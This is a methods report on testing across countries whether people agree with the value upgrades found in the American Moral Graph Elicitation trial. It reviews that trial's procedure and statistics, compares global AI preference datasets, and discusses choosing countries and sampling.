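# Testing across countries whether people agree that one value is wiser than another

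## What a value-upgrade judgment is and what has been tested so far

A value-upgrade judgment is one person's answer to whether someone who used to choose by one value, and now chooses by another, has become wiser. The question comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the right aims. Developers already shape the behaviour of language models with human ratings of their answers or short written lists of principles, but neither method settles which values a model should follow when people disagree. Some researchers therefore propose asking the public which changes of value are improvements. If people judge that changing from value A to value B in a stated context is a gain in wisdom, the change is a value upgrade, and under this proposal a model in that context should act on B.

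*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation and reports the main trial of the idea, in which 500 Americans went through the procedure. Whether people in other countries would endorse the same upgrades is an open question, and how to test this depends on the details of the procedure.

### From interview to values card

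Each participant first picks one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent whose ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer asks how to make him behave. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The participant then tells a chatbot built on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply. People tend to start with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot is instructed to find out what underlies it by asking what they pay attention to in similar choices, what good thing the rule is meant to protect, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it.

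The interview takes this form because Klingefjord and colleagues use "value" in a sense they take from the philosopher Charles Taylor, to mean a criterion for choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone who picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because only that connects to something the person wants to honour. They call the things a person looks for when choosing "attentional policies", and they define a value as a set of non-instrumental policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. A values card lists these policies under a title and a one-line summary. "Honesty" is therefore split into several cards, because one person attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim and another to a bodily sense of whether the words ring true.

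In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card. The software compared each new card with those already in the pool, and if it found one with the same meaning, it showed the participant that card instead. Afterwards, 95% said the merged card represented them well.

One interview, printed in full, suggests that the card format can leave out an important part of a participant's view. A Christian participant, firmly against abortion, ended up with a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She objected that helping a Muslim or a Buddhist follow their faith would violate her own, and she accepted the card only for conversations with fellow Christians. The printed card omits that restriction, which makes it easier for people to agree on than the value she held. It is unknown how often this happened, but a study in countries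 where more people hold exclusive religious views would encounter the problem more often.

### The transition story and the question

The cards alone give a model no way to choose between them, so the next step is to collect comparisons. Klingefjord and colleagues call value B wiser than value A for a given person and context if, once that person has learned to choose by B, they no longer need to choose by A in that context. This can happen because B brings out what really mattered about A, or because B strikes an adequate balance between A and other important values. They distinguish this from a shift in focus, in which a person simply decides that something fundamentally different is important.

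The paper's own example, which this report will use from here on, comes from the homework question. Participants had produced a card called "Inspiring Discipline", which focuses on role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. Another card, "Igniting Curiosity", focuses on moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and on chances to guide them towards their passions. Participants judged that moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in the context "when motivation is an issue". The paper explains that both values serve the same good, a sense of achievement, and that curiosity reaches it more effectively. Moving from curiosity to a third value, a healthy family environment, would be a shift in focus, because both matter and neither explains the other.

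Few people could apply this definition unaided, so GPT-4 writes a transition story, a short account of a fictional person who moves from one value to the other. A first prompt groups cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other. For a pair within a group, GPT-4 then writes notes on what both values were "really about", what the person came to understand about the old value, and how each item on the old card changes given the new one, and turns these notes into a story. Participants read three stories, each alongside its two cards, and answer yes, no or not sure to whether the person became wiser.

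In the story for the running example, the narrator used to push through routines, believing that discipline was the key to success, and often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can lead to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. The story doesn't involve a parent or homework.

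A "yes" to this story is weaker evidence than the definition requires. A reader may think that the narrator learned something and still hold that a ten-year-old needs discipline, in which case curiosity has not replaced discipline for that reader. Klingefjord and colleagues concede in a footnote that the stories cannot guarantee that participants mean "wiser" in the intended way, only make it more likely. The prompts also have GPT-4 assume that the two values share a deeper purpose and name one, so whether a change counts as a gain in wisdom or a shift in focus is largely decided before any participant sees the pair. Klingefjord and colleagues list the model's bias as a limitation and say that more work should establish how far a convincing story can sway people. An obvious check is to test an equally skillful story in which the narrator moves from curiosity to discipline.

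### From answers to winning values

If a majority agrees that the new value is wiser in the given context, the pair becomes an arrow, or edge, in the moral graph, a network whose nodes are values cards. Two accounts of the same trial differ on this rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a report that two of the paper's three authors published in October 2023, gives a stricter version, in which no substantial minority could think that the edge ran the other way and the answers as a whole had to show little spread. The report also lists four possible answers, where the paper has three. The extra one was that the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, which is roughly what the paper calls a shift in focus. With only the paper's three answers, a participant who saw a shift in focus had to choose between "no" and "not sure". Anyone repeating the trial has to pick one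 of these versions, and the choice will affect how many edges the graph has.

To find the best value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the formula that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from values that themselves score highly. In its standard form the score of value $v$ is

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

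where $N$ is the number of values, the sum runs over the values $u$ with an arrow to $v$, $L(u)$ is the number of arrows that leave $u$, and $d$ is a constant, usually 0.85. Take three values with arrows from B to A and from A to D. A and D have one incoming arrow each, but their scores are 1.85 and 2.57 times that of B, because D inherits part of what A received. The authors want this effect. They compare it to asking everyone for a referral to the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

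They also have one case in which the method seemed to help. "Informed Autonomy" was the card that came up most often in interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion. As participants were added, it rose in the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. But the method assumes that wisdom judgments are transitive, so that people who prefer A to B and D to A would also prefer D to B. The authors say this seems to hold for one step and needs more research. The method also makes the winner sensitive to single edges. In the example above, reversing the arrow between A and D would put A first.

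### What the American trial found

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 distinct values and 100 edges. It contained one small cycle, a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the one before it and the first counts as wiser than the last. The researchers left out the edges of that cycle when they combined the results. In about 4% of cases, they recommended neither of two values because the conflict between them did not resolve.

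This is a striking amount of order for a trial that included abortion. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports cases in which a Republican and a Democrat voted for different values but then agreed that a third was wiser than both.

The paper presents the participants' own verdicts as evidence of legitimacy:

| What participants reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
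| Their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph | 89% |
| They had gained respect for the other participants | 75.2% |
| They had learned something about the values of others | 70.3% |

For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, a platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question they considered relevant.

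For the 89% fairness figure, participants saw their own value next to two others, one that people had judged wiser and one that people had judged less wise, and said whether the placing was fair. An appendix gives the same 89% as the share who endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because a person can accept that a vote was fair and still think the majority got it wrong. No one had yet used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute itself expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike. Participants were also not asked whether they thought an appropriate group had been consulted, which is probably the first thing a non-American would want to know about a model with users all over the world.

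Klingefjord and colleagues say they sampled only Americans because of cost, and that it remains to be seen how well the process works in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In an earlier report, the Meaning Alignment Institute was more hopeful, arguing that much apparent disagreement about values is an illusion. Respondents to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes across many countries, say whether they agree that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not what faith or science protects in their lives. The institute suggests that there might be much more agreement if they were asked about that as well. The conjecture is reasonable, but agreement between Republicans and Democrats is weak support for it, because they share a language, a school system and much popular culture, and both received the same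 story in the same English words.

### How thin each edge is

Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many people judged each story, but the average can be at most 15 judgments per edge. Five hundred people reading three stories each would give 1,500 judgments for 100 edges. The average is lower if any of those judgments went to pairs that never became edges.

If 8 out of 15 people say yes, that majority is enough to make an edge under the paper's rule. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of yes answers in the population (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 30% to 75%, so a clear majority of the population could be against the upgrade. With 15 answers, at least 12 must be yes for the whole interval to lie above 50%. The interval for 12 yes answers is 55% to 93%.

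The 2023 report instead gives 71 as the number of potential edges with enough votes for consideration. The team dropped 2 of them because people disagreed about the direction. Neither publication explains how 71 became 100. Even if every judgment had gone to those 71 pairs, they would average 21 votes each, and a bare majority of 11 would still leave a wide interval, from 32% to 72%. The institute released the trial's data with its report, and checking the actual votes per edge there would help anyone planning a replication before they choose a sample size.

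Bare majorities are the worst case. Participants reportedly agreed overwhelmingly on the direction of the transitions, and if so, many edges must rest on lopsided votes. Even so, small samples make comparisons between countries unreliable. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries would endorse a certain upgrade, and 15 people are asked in each. Each sample has a 79% chance of showing a majority, so the two samples will point to different conclusions about one time in three, even though both countries have the same level of support. If the American trial were repeated in America, it would probably lose some of its edges too.

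Participants chose their own scenario, and the software then picked the three stories closest in theme to the value they had expressed. The people who judged each edge were therefore not a random sample of the 500, and the majority for curiosity over discipline came from people who already had related concerns. If Nigerian participants picked the parenting question for different reasons than Americans did, the two groups of judges would differ before they read any stories.

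### No known run outside the United States

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a global run with 100 scenarios instead of 3, and estimated that participants and computing would cost $50,000. There is no sign that this run took place. Later work focused on synthetic data. *Research Applications*, the institute's list of projects, describes the funded next step as a large synthetic moral graph for training an open model. *Wise AI*, a grant page by Klingefjord, describes the same step, with crowd workers judging the finished model. The programme did produce a model, the institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, which was trained on synthetic conversations and lists English as its only language.

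By 2025 the group had moved on to a broader agenda, the joint alignment of AI systems and institutions, which *Full-Stack Alignment* sets out (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025). The Meaning Alignment Institute's newsletter page lists posts up to February 2026, and none of the titles mentions a trial in another country, though an unpublished one may exist. A synthetic graph cannot replace such a trial, because the human judgments were supposed to check a language model's predictions of what people would call wiser.

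### Four things "it replicates" could mean

If a team tests the discipline-to-curiosity story in Nigeria and reports that the upgrade replicates, they could mean that the direction is the same: most Nigerians, like most of the Americans who judged it, think that moving from discipline to curiosity makes a person wiser and that the opposite move does not. A shared moral graph needs at least this much agreement. A majority of yes answers is not enough to show it, because people who would say yes to any well-told story of personal growth have not judged which value is wiser.

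A claim about the strength of agreement is more demanding than one about direction. If 85% of Americans and 55% of Nigerians endorse the upgrade, the majority rule produces the same arrow in both countries. A developer who sees only the arrow would treat the near-consensus in the United States and the divided public in Nigeria alike.

However, a model ultimately acts on the winning values, and these can differ between countries even where every shared edge agrees. A Nigerian participant might add a card describing a child's duty to the family, and most Nigerians might judge it wiser than both discipline and curiosity. The American edge between discipline and curiosity would still hold, but the advice to the parent would change completely. To compare winners, a team has to run the whole procedure in each country, including the interviews, because translated American stories will not reveal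 a value that no American put forward. Pooling the answers from all countries does not avoid the problem, because where two countries disagree about an edge's direction, the pooled graph will contain either a loop or the direction favored by the country with more participants.

These comparisons all assume that people in both countries understood the question in the same way. The nearest word for "wiser" in another language may suggest cleverness, age or piety. Readers in one place may judge whether the narrator learned something true, and readers in another whether the narrator ended up happier. Survey statisticians can test part of this assumption by checking for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying attitude have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever their country. If that condition fails, people in Ohio and Lagos may have answered different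 questions even if 70% said yes in both places, and any difference between the two percentages may come from the wording alone.

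## What existing global AI projects can and cannot show

Several projects have collected views from many countries to guide how AI models behave. Most of their participants chose between a model's answers or gave opinions about AI. As far as the published reports show, none of the projects had people in countries such as Nigeria and Brazil judge whether a person who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser. Such data might have made a new study unnecessary. The existing data might still help, depending on who took part, which languages they used, what questions they answered and how many came from each country.

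### Choosing between a model's answers

Developers often learn what people want from a model by showing them several answers to the same prompt and recording which they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) extended this method to 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their background and values in a survey, then talked to language models about topics they chose. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations, including two about something important to them and two about something that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

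PRISM's participants were all English speakers recruited through Prolific, the platform also used for the American trial. Prolific is an opt-in panel, meaning that people sign up to answer online surveys, usually for pay. Kirk and colleagues recruited at least 300 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom, matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender. They also set up separate studies in 33 other countries, wherever Prolific had more than one eligible worker. That leaves at most 900 people for those countries, an average of about 27 each. PRISM therefore supports conclusions about Americans and Britons but hardly any about any other single country. Even the two matched samples differed somewhat from recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct for this.

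Kirk and colleagues found modest differences between groups. When they predicted the topic of a conversation from the participant's gender, age, region, ethnicity and religion, 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1%. People from every other region raised abortion less often than Americans did, so the American trial's scenarios may not suit other countries. People also preferred different answers within clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists.

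The researchers then ranked the 21 models with a method inspired by PageRank, the formula used to pick the moral graph's winning values. The ranking depended on which participants were counted. One model fell four places among Americans, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because rankings from random groups of 100 participants were so noisy that the top ten models were nearly tied. The winners of a moral graph built from small national samples could be just as unstable.

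PRISM lists further limits. Its sample is still mostly White, Western and educated, and paid survey takers may not behave like ordinary users. Participants chose their own topics, which made the conversations realistic but meant that few people judged the same thing. Slider scores are also hard to compare, since two people who like a response equally may give it different scores.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, has much better national samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Professional translators translated the material into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, so on average about 1,000 people per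 country judged each prompt.

For every prompt, participants picked one of four answers. One was a language model's default reply. The researchers had curated the other three, with two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one in between. The analysis uses two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first contrasts secular, rational values with religious and traditional ones. The second contrasts self-expression, which emphasises individual autonomy, with survival, which emphasises economic and physical security. In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answer, but a substantial share leaned clearly towards each combination of values, which a single percentage per country would not show.

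Zhang and colleagues also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of the human preference scores. This matters for the American upgrades because GPT-4 proposed the pairs of values and wrote the stories. Moving from discipline to curiosity fits the same lean, since it puts a child's interests ahead of an adult's rules. The American majority may still be right about this change, but nobody can tell how much of its direction came from the model. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. A team that has a model write new stories in each language could therefore mistake a shift in the model's output for a difference between countries.

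OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is smaller but gets closer to people's reasons. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They had to read English but could write their explanations in their native language. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of 37 for each of the other countries. OpenAI wanted to know whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. When a model ranked the answers according to the Spec, its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80% of the time. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left cultural divides for later research.

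*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released the reasons from the same exercise as a dataset. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary, and another, which conflicts with it, was to add the Islamic context that explains the practice. Such lists resemble values cards more than a bare ranking does, but they describe what an answer should contain, while a card describes what a person attends to when choosing.

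The criteria also partly carried over to new people. In a follow-up that included 297 newcomers from 31 countries, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the original exercise had only about 17 contributors per prompt across 19 countries. That is fewer than one person per country on average, which is too few to compare two countries' views on a single prompt.

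### Why a preferred answer is not a judgment about wisdom

People's preferences between answers partly reflect things other than values. Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers, numbered points and closing questions raised scores, and refusals lowered them. However, the features they tested explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Writing answers that differ mainly in values, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

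Even a preference based only on values does not show whether people think one value is wiser than another. Suppose Brazilians choose between two replies to the parent in the homework example, and 60% prefer the reply that appeals to the boy's curiosity. The other 40% must then prefer discipline. People judge each transition story separately, so those shares need not add up to 100%. Perhaps 60% would say that a narrator who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, and 55% would say the same about a narrator who moved from curiosity to discipline. Or most people might say no to both stories because they see the two values as separate concerns. Preferences could split 60 to 40 in either case, so they cannot distinguish a value upgrade from a shift in focus or from a general liking for stories of personal growth.

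People also choose answers to suit their circumstances. A mother whose son has an exam next week may want firm advice now and still think that parents who learn to rely on curiosity are wiser. Kirk and colleagues also worry that people may prefer what is bad for them because they are short-sighted or lack information. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A transition story at least includes what the narrator learned about the old value, which a choice between finished answers leaves out.

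Preferences between model replies could still serve as a partial check. Suppose most people in a country say curiosity is wiser than discipline for the parent in a story, but the same people prefer the reply that recommends discipline. A team should then doubt that curiosity is an upgrade from discipline. Either the story or its translation misled people, or they don't want a model to act on the value they consider wiser. Checking for this mismatch would require giving both tasks to the same participants, which none of these projects did.

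### Asking the world about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, organizes Global Dialogues, a series of online discussions about AI that aims to reach a cross-section of the world. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on 2025, counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, gives six rounds and over 10,000 people. The first count fits better with rounds of about 1,000 people each.

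*How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how participants were recruited. It is a case study published by Prolific, which supplied the participants and has an interest in making the method look good. Prolific grouped countries into regions and gave each region a share of places equal to its share of the world's population. Southeast Asia, for example, got 8.5%. Prolific also balanced the sample by sex and country where it has many members, but where it has few, anyone from the region could join until the places ran out.

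"Representative" therefore means only that the regions have the right weights. The Indonesians in the sample may not resemble Indonesians in general, and Indonesia may not have its proper share of the places given to Southeast Asia. The results also suggest that participants are unusually involved with AI. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 67% of them use it for emotional support at least monthly, which is hard to believe of the world population, since many people have no internet access.

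Participants join a 30-minute session on Remesh, a platform for large online conversations. They answer questions in their own words and vote on each other's answers, and a predictive algorithm helps rank the answers by how much agreement they attract. The organizers machine-translate their questions into seven languages and have people adapt the translations, and Remesh translates what participants write during the session. Participants therefore often vote on a machine translation of another person's answer. This may do little harm for broad opinions, but a value-upgrade judgment can depend on a single word such as "wiser".

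Even with perfect recruitment and translation, the number of people per country would be too small. Replying to a reader who asked about methods, the Collective Intelligence Project put one round at 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, which is about 14 per country. If half of 14 randomly chosen people say yes, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{14}} \approx 0.26$$

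or about 26 percentage points either way. The true share could then lie anywhere between 24% and 76%. Wilson's method narrows the margin only to 23 points. For the difference between two such countries, the margin by the simple formula is about 37 points, so even a gap of 30 points could be chance.

The number of participants per country varies a lot around the average of 14, because the quotas follow population and a few large countries may supply many more people. Estimates for regions are more precise than those for countries. Southeast Asia's 85 places per round would give a margin of error of about 11 points if those people were a random sample of the region. Pooling all the 2025 participants would give the average country about 86 people and a similar margin, but only for questions asked in every round.

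The published summaries also use the same figure, 58%, for three different findings. Banks reports that 58% of people trust their chatbots and 30% trust their elected representatives. *How the World Lives with AI*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 58% trust chatbots more than their representatives, and that 37% think AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. The Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 58% think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. The figures may come from different rounds or different wordings, or someone may have mixed them up. Anyone who uses them should check the raw data, which are public.

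Other surveys reach far more people per country. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* reached about 1,000 respondents in each country, mostly by telephone. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 3 points. In 2026, Gallup is measuring awareness of AI, its use and attitudes toward it in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, warn that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because experience with AI varies so much. Alavi, Flek and Mai (2025), in *Pluralistic AI Alignment*, report a much smaller cross-cultural pilot survey on how users perceive the value alignment of AI systems and whether they would give up some accuracy for better alignment.

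These are all questions about AI. Someone who trusts chatbots and someone who fears them may agree completely about discipline and curiosity. Knowing that people want a model to share their values, which is close to what Alavi and colleagues studied, also doesn't tell us what those values are or whether changing them would be an improvement. The answers could help a team judge whether people in a country would accept a model trained on a moral graph, but not which edges the graph should contain.

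### Preferences written from survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cost of new recruitment by starting from existing interviews in the Integrated Values Survey. This survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. *PLURAL* uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, including Japan, Brazil, Russia and Zimbabwe, and keeps the questions about how people ought to live, such as which qualities children should have.

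Language models then turned the answers into training data. For each respondent and each group of related questions, a model generated five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice. For each situation, it wrote one reply that matched the person's survey answers and one that contradicted them. For example, a respondent who valued obedience in children might be portrayed as a parent asking about homework, with the firm reply marked as preferred. The dataset contains roughly 500,000 triplets, each with a prompt, a preferred reply and a dispreferred reply, all in English.

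No respondent saw the triplets. The evidence about people consists of 2,000 sets of survey answers, however many triplets the models write from them, and converting the answers into triplets loses some information. In a test on five countries, a statistical classifier identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers and 78% of the time from the triplets, against 20% for guessing. Agarwal and colleagues chose 100 people per country because simulated samples of that size closely matched each country's mix of sex, age and education, but the margin of error for one country is still about 10 percentage points. The full survey is therefore a better source for questions such as how many Japanese people value obedience in children.

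The survey answers don't show whether people agree that one value is wiser than another. Two countries might differ widely in how many people value obedience and still agree that a parent who learns to rely on a child's curiosity has become wiser. Countries with similar answers about obedience might disagree about whether that parent has become wiser.

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on the triplets from single countries and recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific to evaluate them. The evaluators compared a reply from a trained model with one from a comparison model and said which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They preferred the trained model to the original untrained one with a probability of 66%. But people can consider a value typical of their country without considering it wise. A Japanese evaluator, for example, may know that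 discipline is typical of Japan and still think curiosity wiser.

The PLURAL results are a reason not to use models tuned for each country in place of people to judge the transition stories. After training by the main method, the country models kept only about 18% of the variation between the real countries' cultural profiles. Simulated Brazilians and Japanese would probably agree with each other far more than real ones do, and an upgrade would appear to replicate because the method had removed the differences.

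### How the samples compare

The margins of error below are for a yes-or-no question on which a country splits evenly. They are calculated for simple random samples, which none of the online projects used, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Project | Who took part | Languages | What people did | People per country, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Prolific members, census-matched only in the US and UK | English | Rated model answers | 300 or more in the US and UK (6 points), at most about 27 on average elsewhere (19 points) |
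| Meta's five-country study (Zhang and colleagues) | YouGov samples matched to each country | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Picked one of four answers | About 3,000 on average (2 points) |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | English, with explanations in any language | Ranked answers and rated criteria | About 330 in the US (5 points), 37 on average elsewhere (16 points) |
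| Global Dialogues (Collective Intelligence Project) | Prolific members, with quotas by world region | Seven | Gave opinions on AI and voted on others' | About 14 on average per round (26 points) |
| PLURAL (Agarwal and colleagues) | Subsamples of national surveys | Local languages for the survey, English for the dataset | Answered survey questions about values | 100 (10 points) |

Meta's study has the strongest samples and the most careful translation, but it covers only five countries, three of them Western. In India it offered only Hindi and English, which leaves out people who read only another language, such as Tamil or Bengali. The study is the best existing model for a value-upgrade study because all participants judged items from one fixed set, whereas the American trial matched the stories to each participant.

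### What a new study can reuse

Prolific is the quickest way to reach people in many countries, but it has too few participants in some of them. Agarwal and colleagues had to drop Malaysia and Zimbabwe from their human evaluation for this reason. Even in countries with enough participants, the samples were unusual. Of the 68 Indian evaluators, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Prolific is therefore suitable for pilots and for countries where it has many members. A company such as YouGov can supply larger matched samples where it operates. Telephone interviews reach people without a computer, but two values cards and a story are a lot to take in by ear.

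Researchers could use Global Dialogues to test a story cheaply before paying for national samples. On its project page, *Global Dialogues*, the Collective Intelligence Project invites outside researchers to submit questions for future rounds. One transition story with a yes, no or not sure answer would take up little of a session, and asking for reasons would show whether people in different language groups had understood the story in the same way. A round couldn't settle whether people in Nigeria agree that one value is wiser than another, but it could expose a badly worded story. The organization planned panels for 2026 that would question the same people repeatedly. If these go ahead, they could also show whether someone who calls curiosity wiser in March still does so in September.

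Values cards could be drafted from text in the open datasets. When asked for their guiding principles, for example the values they would teach their children, PRISM participants answered in their own words. CoVal contains about 15,000 criteria. Meta's researchers have also released a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries, 44% of them with a written explanation. These texts could add values that no American put forward, though PRISM's come only from people who can write English. A card made from them would still need approval from someone who holds the value, as in the original interviews.

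PRISM's participant profiles are worth copying almost unchanged. Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to the person's age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity, country of birth and country of residence. They let people describe their religion and ethnicity in their own words, because no fixed list suits every country, and grouped the answers afterwards. If a team finds that Brazilians and Americans disagree about an upgrade, it can use such profiles to check whether religious Brazilians also disagree with religious Americans. If they don't, the overall disagreement may be due to one sample being more religious than the other and have little to do with nationality.

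Counting answers can reveal a disagreement, but discussion formats like the one on Remesh can also explain it. However, participants in a discussion can influence each other, and their judgments are no longer independent once they have seen which view is popular. A team that wants both explanations and independent judgments should ask each person privately, then open the discussion, then ask again. The private answers would show whether people in that country agree that one value is wiser than the other, and the second round would show whether that agreement survives hearing objections.

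## Choosing countries and recruiting participants

A country is most useful to the study if there is some reason to think its people might reverse the judgment. Replicating an American upgrade in Canada, Australia and the Netherlands would leave researchers knowing little more about whether Nigerians agree with it. In the running example, people who want children to obey and work hard, and who care little about imagination, might call the move from discipline to curiosity a loss.

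The World Values Survey asks about this directly. Respondents see eleven qualities that children can learn at home and pick up to five that they consider especially important. King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) compares the answers from 24 countries. These are the percentages for six of them:

| Country and year | Independence | Imagination | Obedience | Hard work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
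| Sweden, 2017/18 | 66 | 44 | 7 | 8 |
| Japan, 2019 | 60 | 40 | 3 | 25 |
| United States, 2017 | 56 | 30 | 21 | 68 |
| China, 2018 | 79 | 22 | 6 | 71 |
| Mexico, 2018 | 33 | 20 | 57 | 39 |
| Nigeria, 2017/18 | 31 | 14 | 58 | 74 |

Fewer Chinese than Americans picked obedience as important for children, and far more picked independence, so someone who chose countries by reputation might have wrongly chosen China as the place where parents want obedience. China does resemble Nigeria in the high value people place on hard work.

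The six countries are more informative together than separately. Suppose Nigerians reject the upgrade. If Mexicans also reject it and the Chinese accept it, a high regard for obedience is the more likely reason. If the Chinese reject it and Mexicans accept it, a high regard for hard work is more likely. Religion could also explain why Nigerians reject it, since 73% of Nigerians picked religious faith, against 32% of Mexicans. Adding Indonesia would help separate faith from obedience, because 75% of Indonesians picked faith but only 32% picked obedience. Even seven countries could only suggest an explanation, because they also differ in wealth, schooling and much else.

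The question's list does not include "discipline" or "curiosity", so hard work, obedience and imagination have to serve as proxies. Respondents can also choose no more than five qualities, so a Japanese parent who left out obedience may value it but value five other qualities more.

Countries chosen for their extremes do not represent the world, so averaging their results would be meaningless. The choice of countries also depends on which upgrade is being tested. For a pair of values from the abortion scenario, a team would do better to start from the survey's question on whether abortion can be justified. Before fieldwork, the team should write down in which countries it expects participants to resist the upgrade and why, because otherwise it can find a cultural explanation for any result.

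### Countries that share a history

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have taken their customs from each other or from a common source, in which case Tylor had counted the same case several times. Researchers call this Galton's problem, and it applies to any claim that a judgment about which value is wiser replicates in a certain number of countries.

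Norway and Sweden have closely related languages, a Lutheran past and similar schools. They are also the two countries of the 24 where the fewest people picked hard work, and their figures for imagination are 43% and 44%. If Swedes endorse curiosity over discipline, the same result in Norway is hardly news. If the results of $n$ countries all correlate with each other at $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

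$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent countries. Four Nordic countries with a correlation of 0.8 would count as about 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation for value-upgrade judgments, but the formula shows how little a fifth or sixth similar country adds.

Countries that are far apart may not be independent samples either. In Spain 41% picked obedience, which is closer to Brazil (43%) than to neighbouring France (26%) or Italy (23%). That could be a coincidence, but colonial history gave Spain and much of Latin America a common church and closely related languages. A sensible rule is to take one country from each group with a shared history like this and spend the savings on larger samples.

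Although the countries should generally be unrelated, one related pair that shares a language, such as Mexico and Spain, is worth including if the team counts it as a check on the wording and not as two replications. Mexicans and Spaniards could read almost the same Spanish story, so translation would be an unlikely cause of any disagreement between them.

### How the World Values Survey draws its samples

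The World Values Survey is the obvious standard for sampling ordinary people in many countries. Wave 7 (2017–2022) required a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The population was everyone aged 18 or over who had lived in a private household in the country for the past six months, whatever their citizenship.

The World Values Survey set a minimum effective sample size for each country, meaning the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision. The minimum was 1,000 for countries with under 2 million people, 1,200 for larger ones and 1,500 for very large and diverse ones such as China, Brazil and the United States. Teams have to interview more people than this, because they save on travel by interviewing several people in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. If this and the weighting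 raise the variance by half, a team needs 1,800 interviews to reach an effective sample size of 1,200. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay were the only countries that planned less than the minimum.

Most participants answered an interviewer in person, but Canadians and the Dutch answered online, and Americans answered online or by telephone. Part of the gap between Americans and Nigerians in the table above may therefore come from the way they were asked. The survey supplied the questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each team had to translate it into every language spoken by at least 15% of the country's population. That threshold works well in Mexico but would fail in India, where Hindi is the only first language that meets it. A value-upgrade study in India should set a lower threshold.

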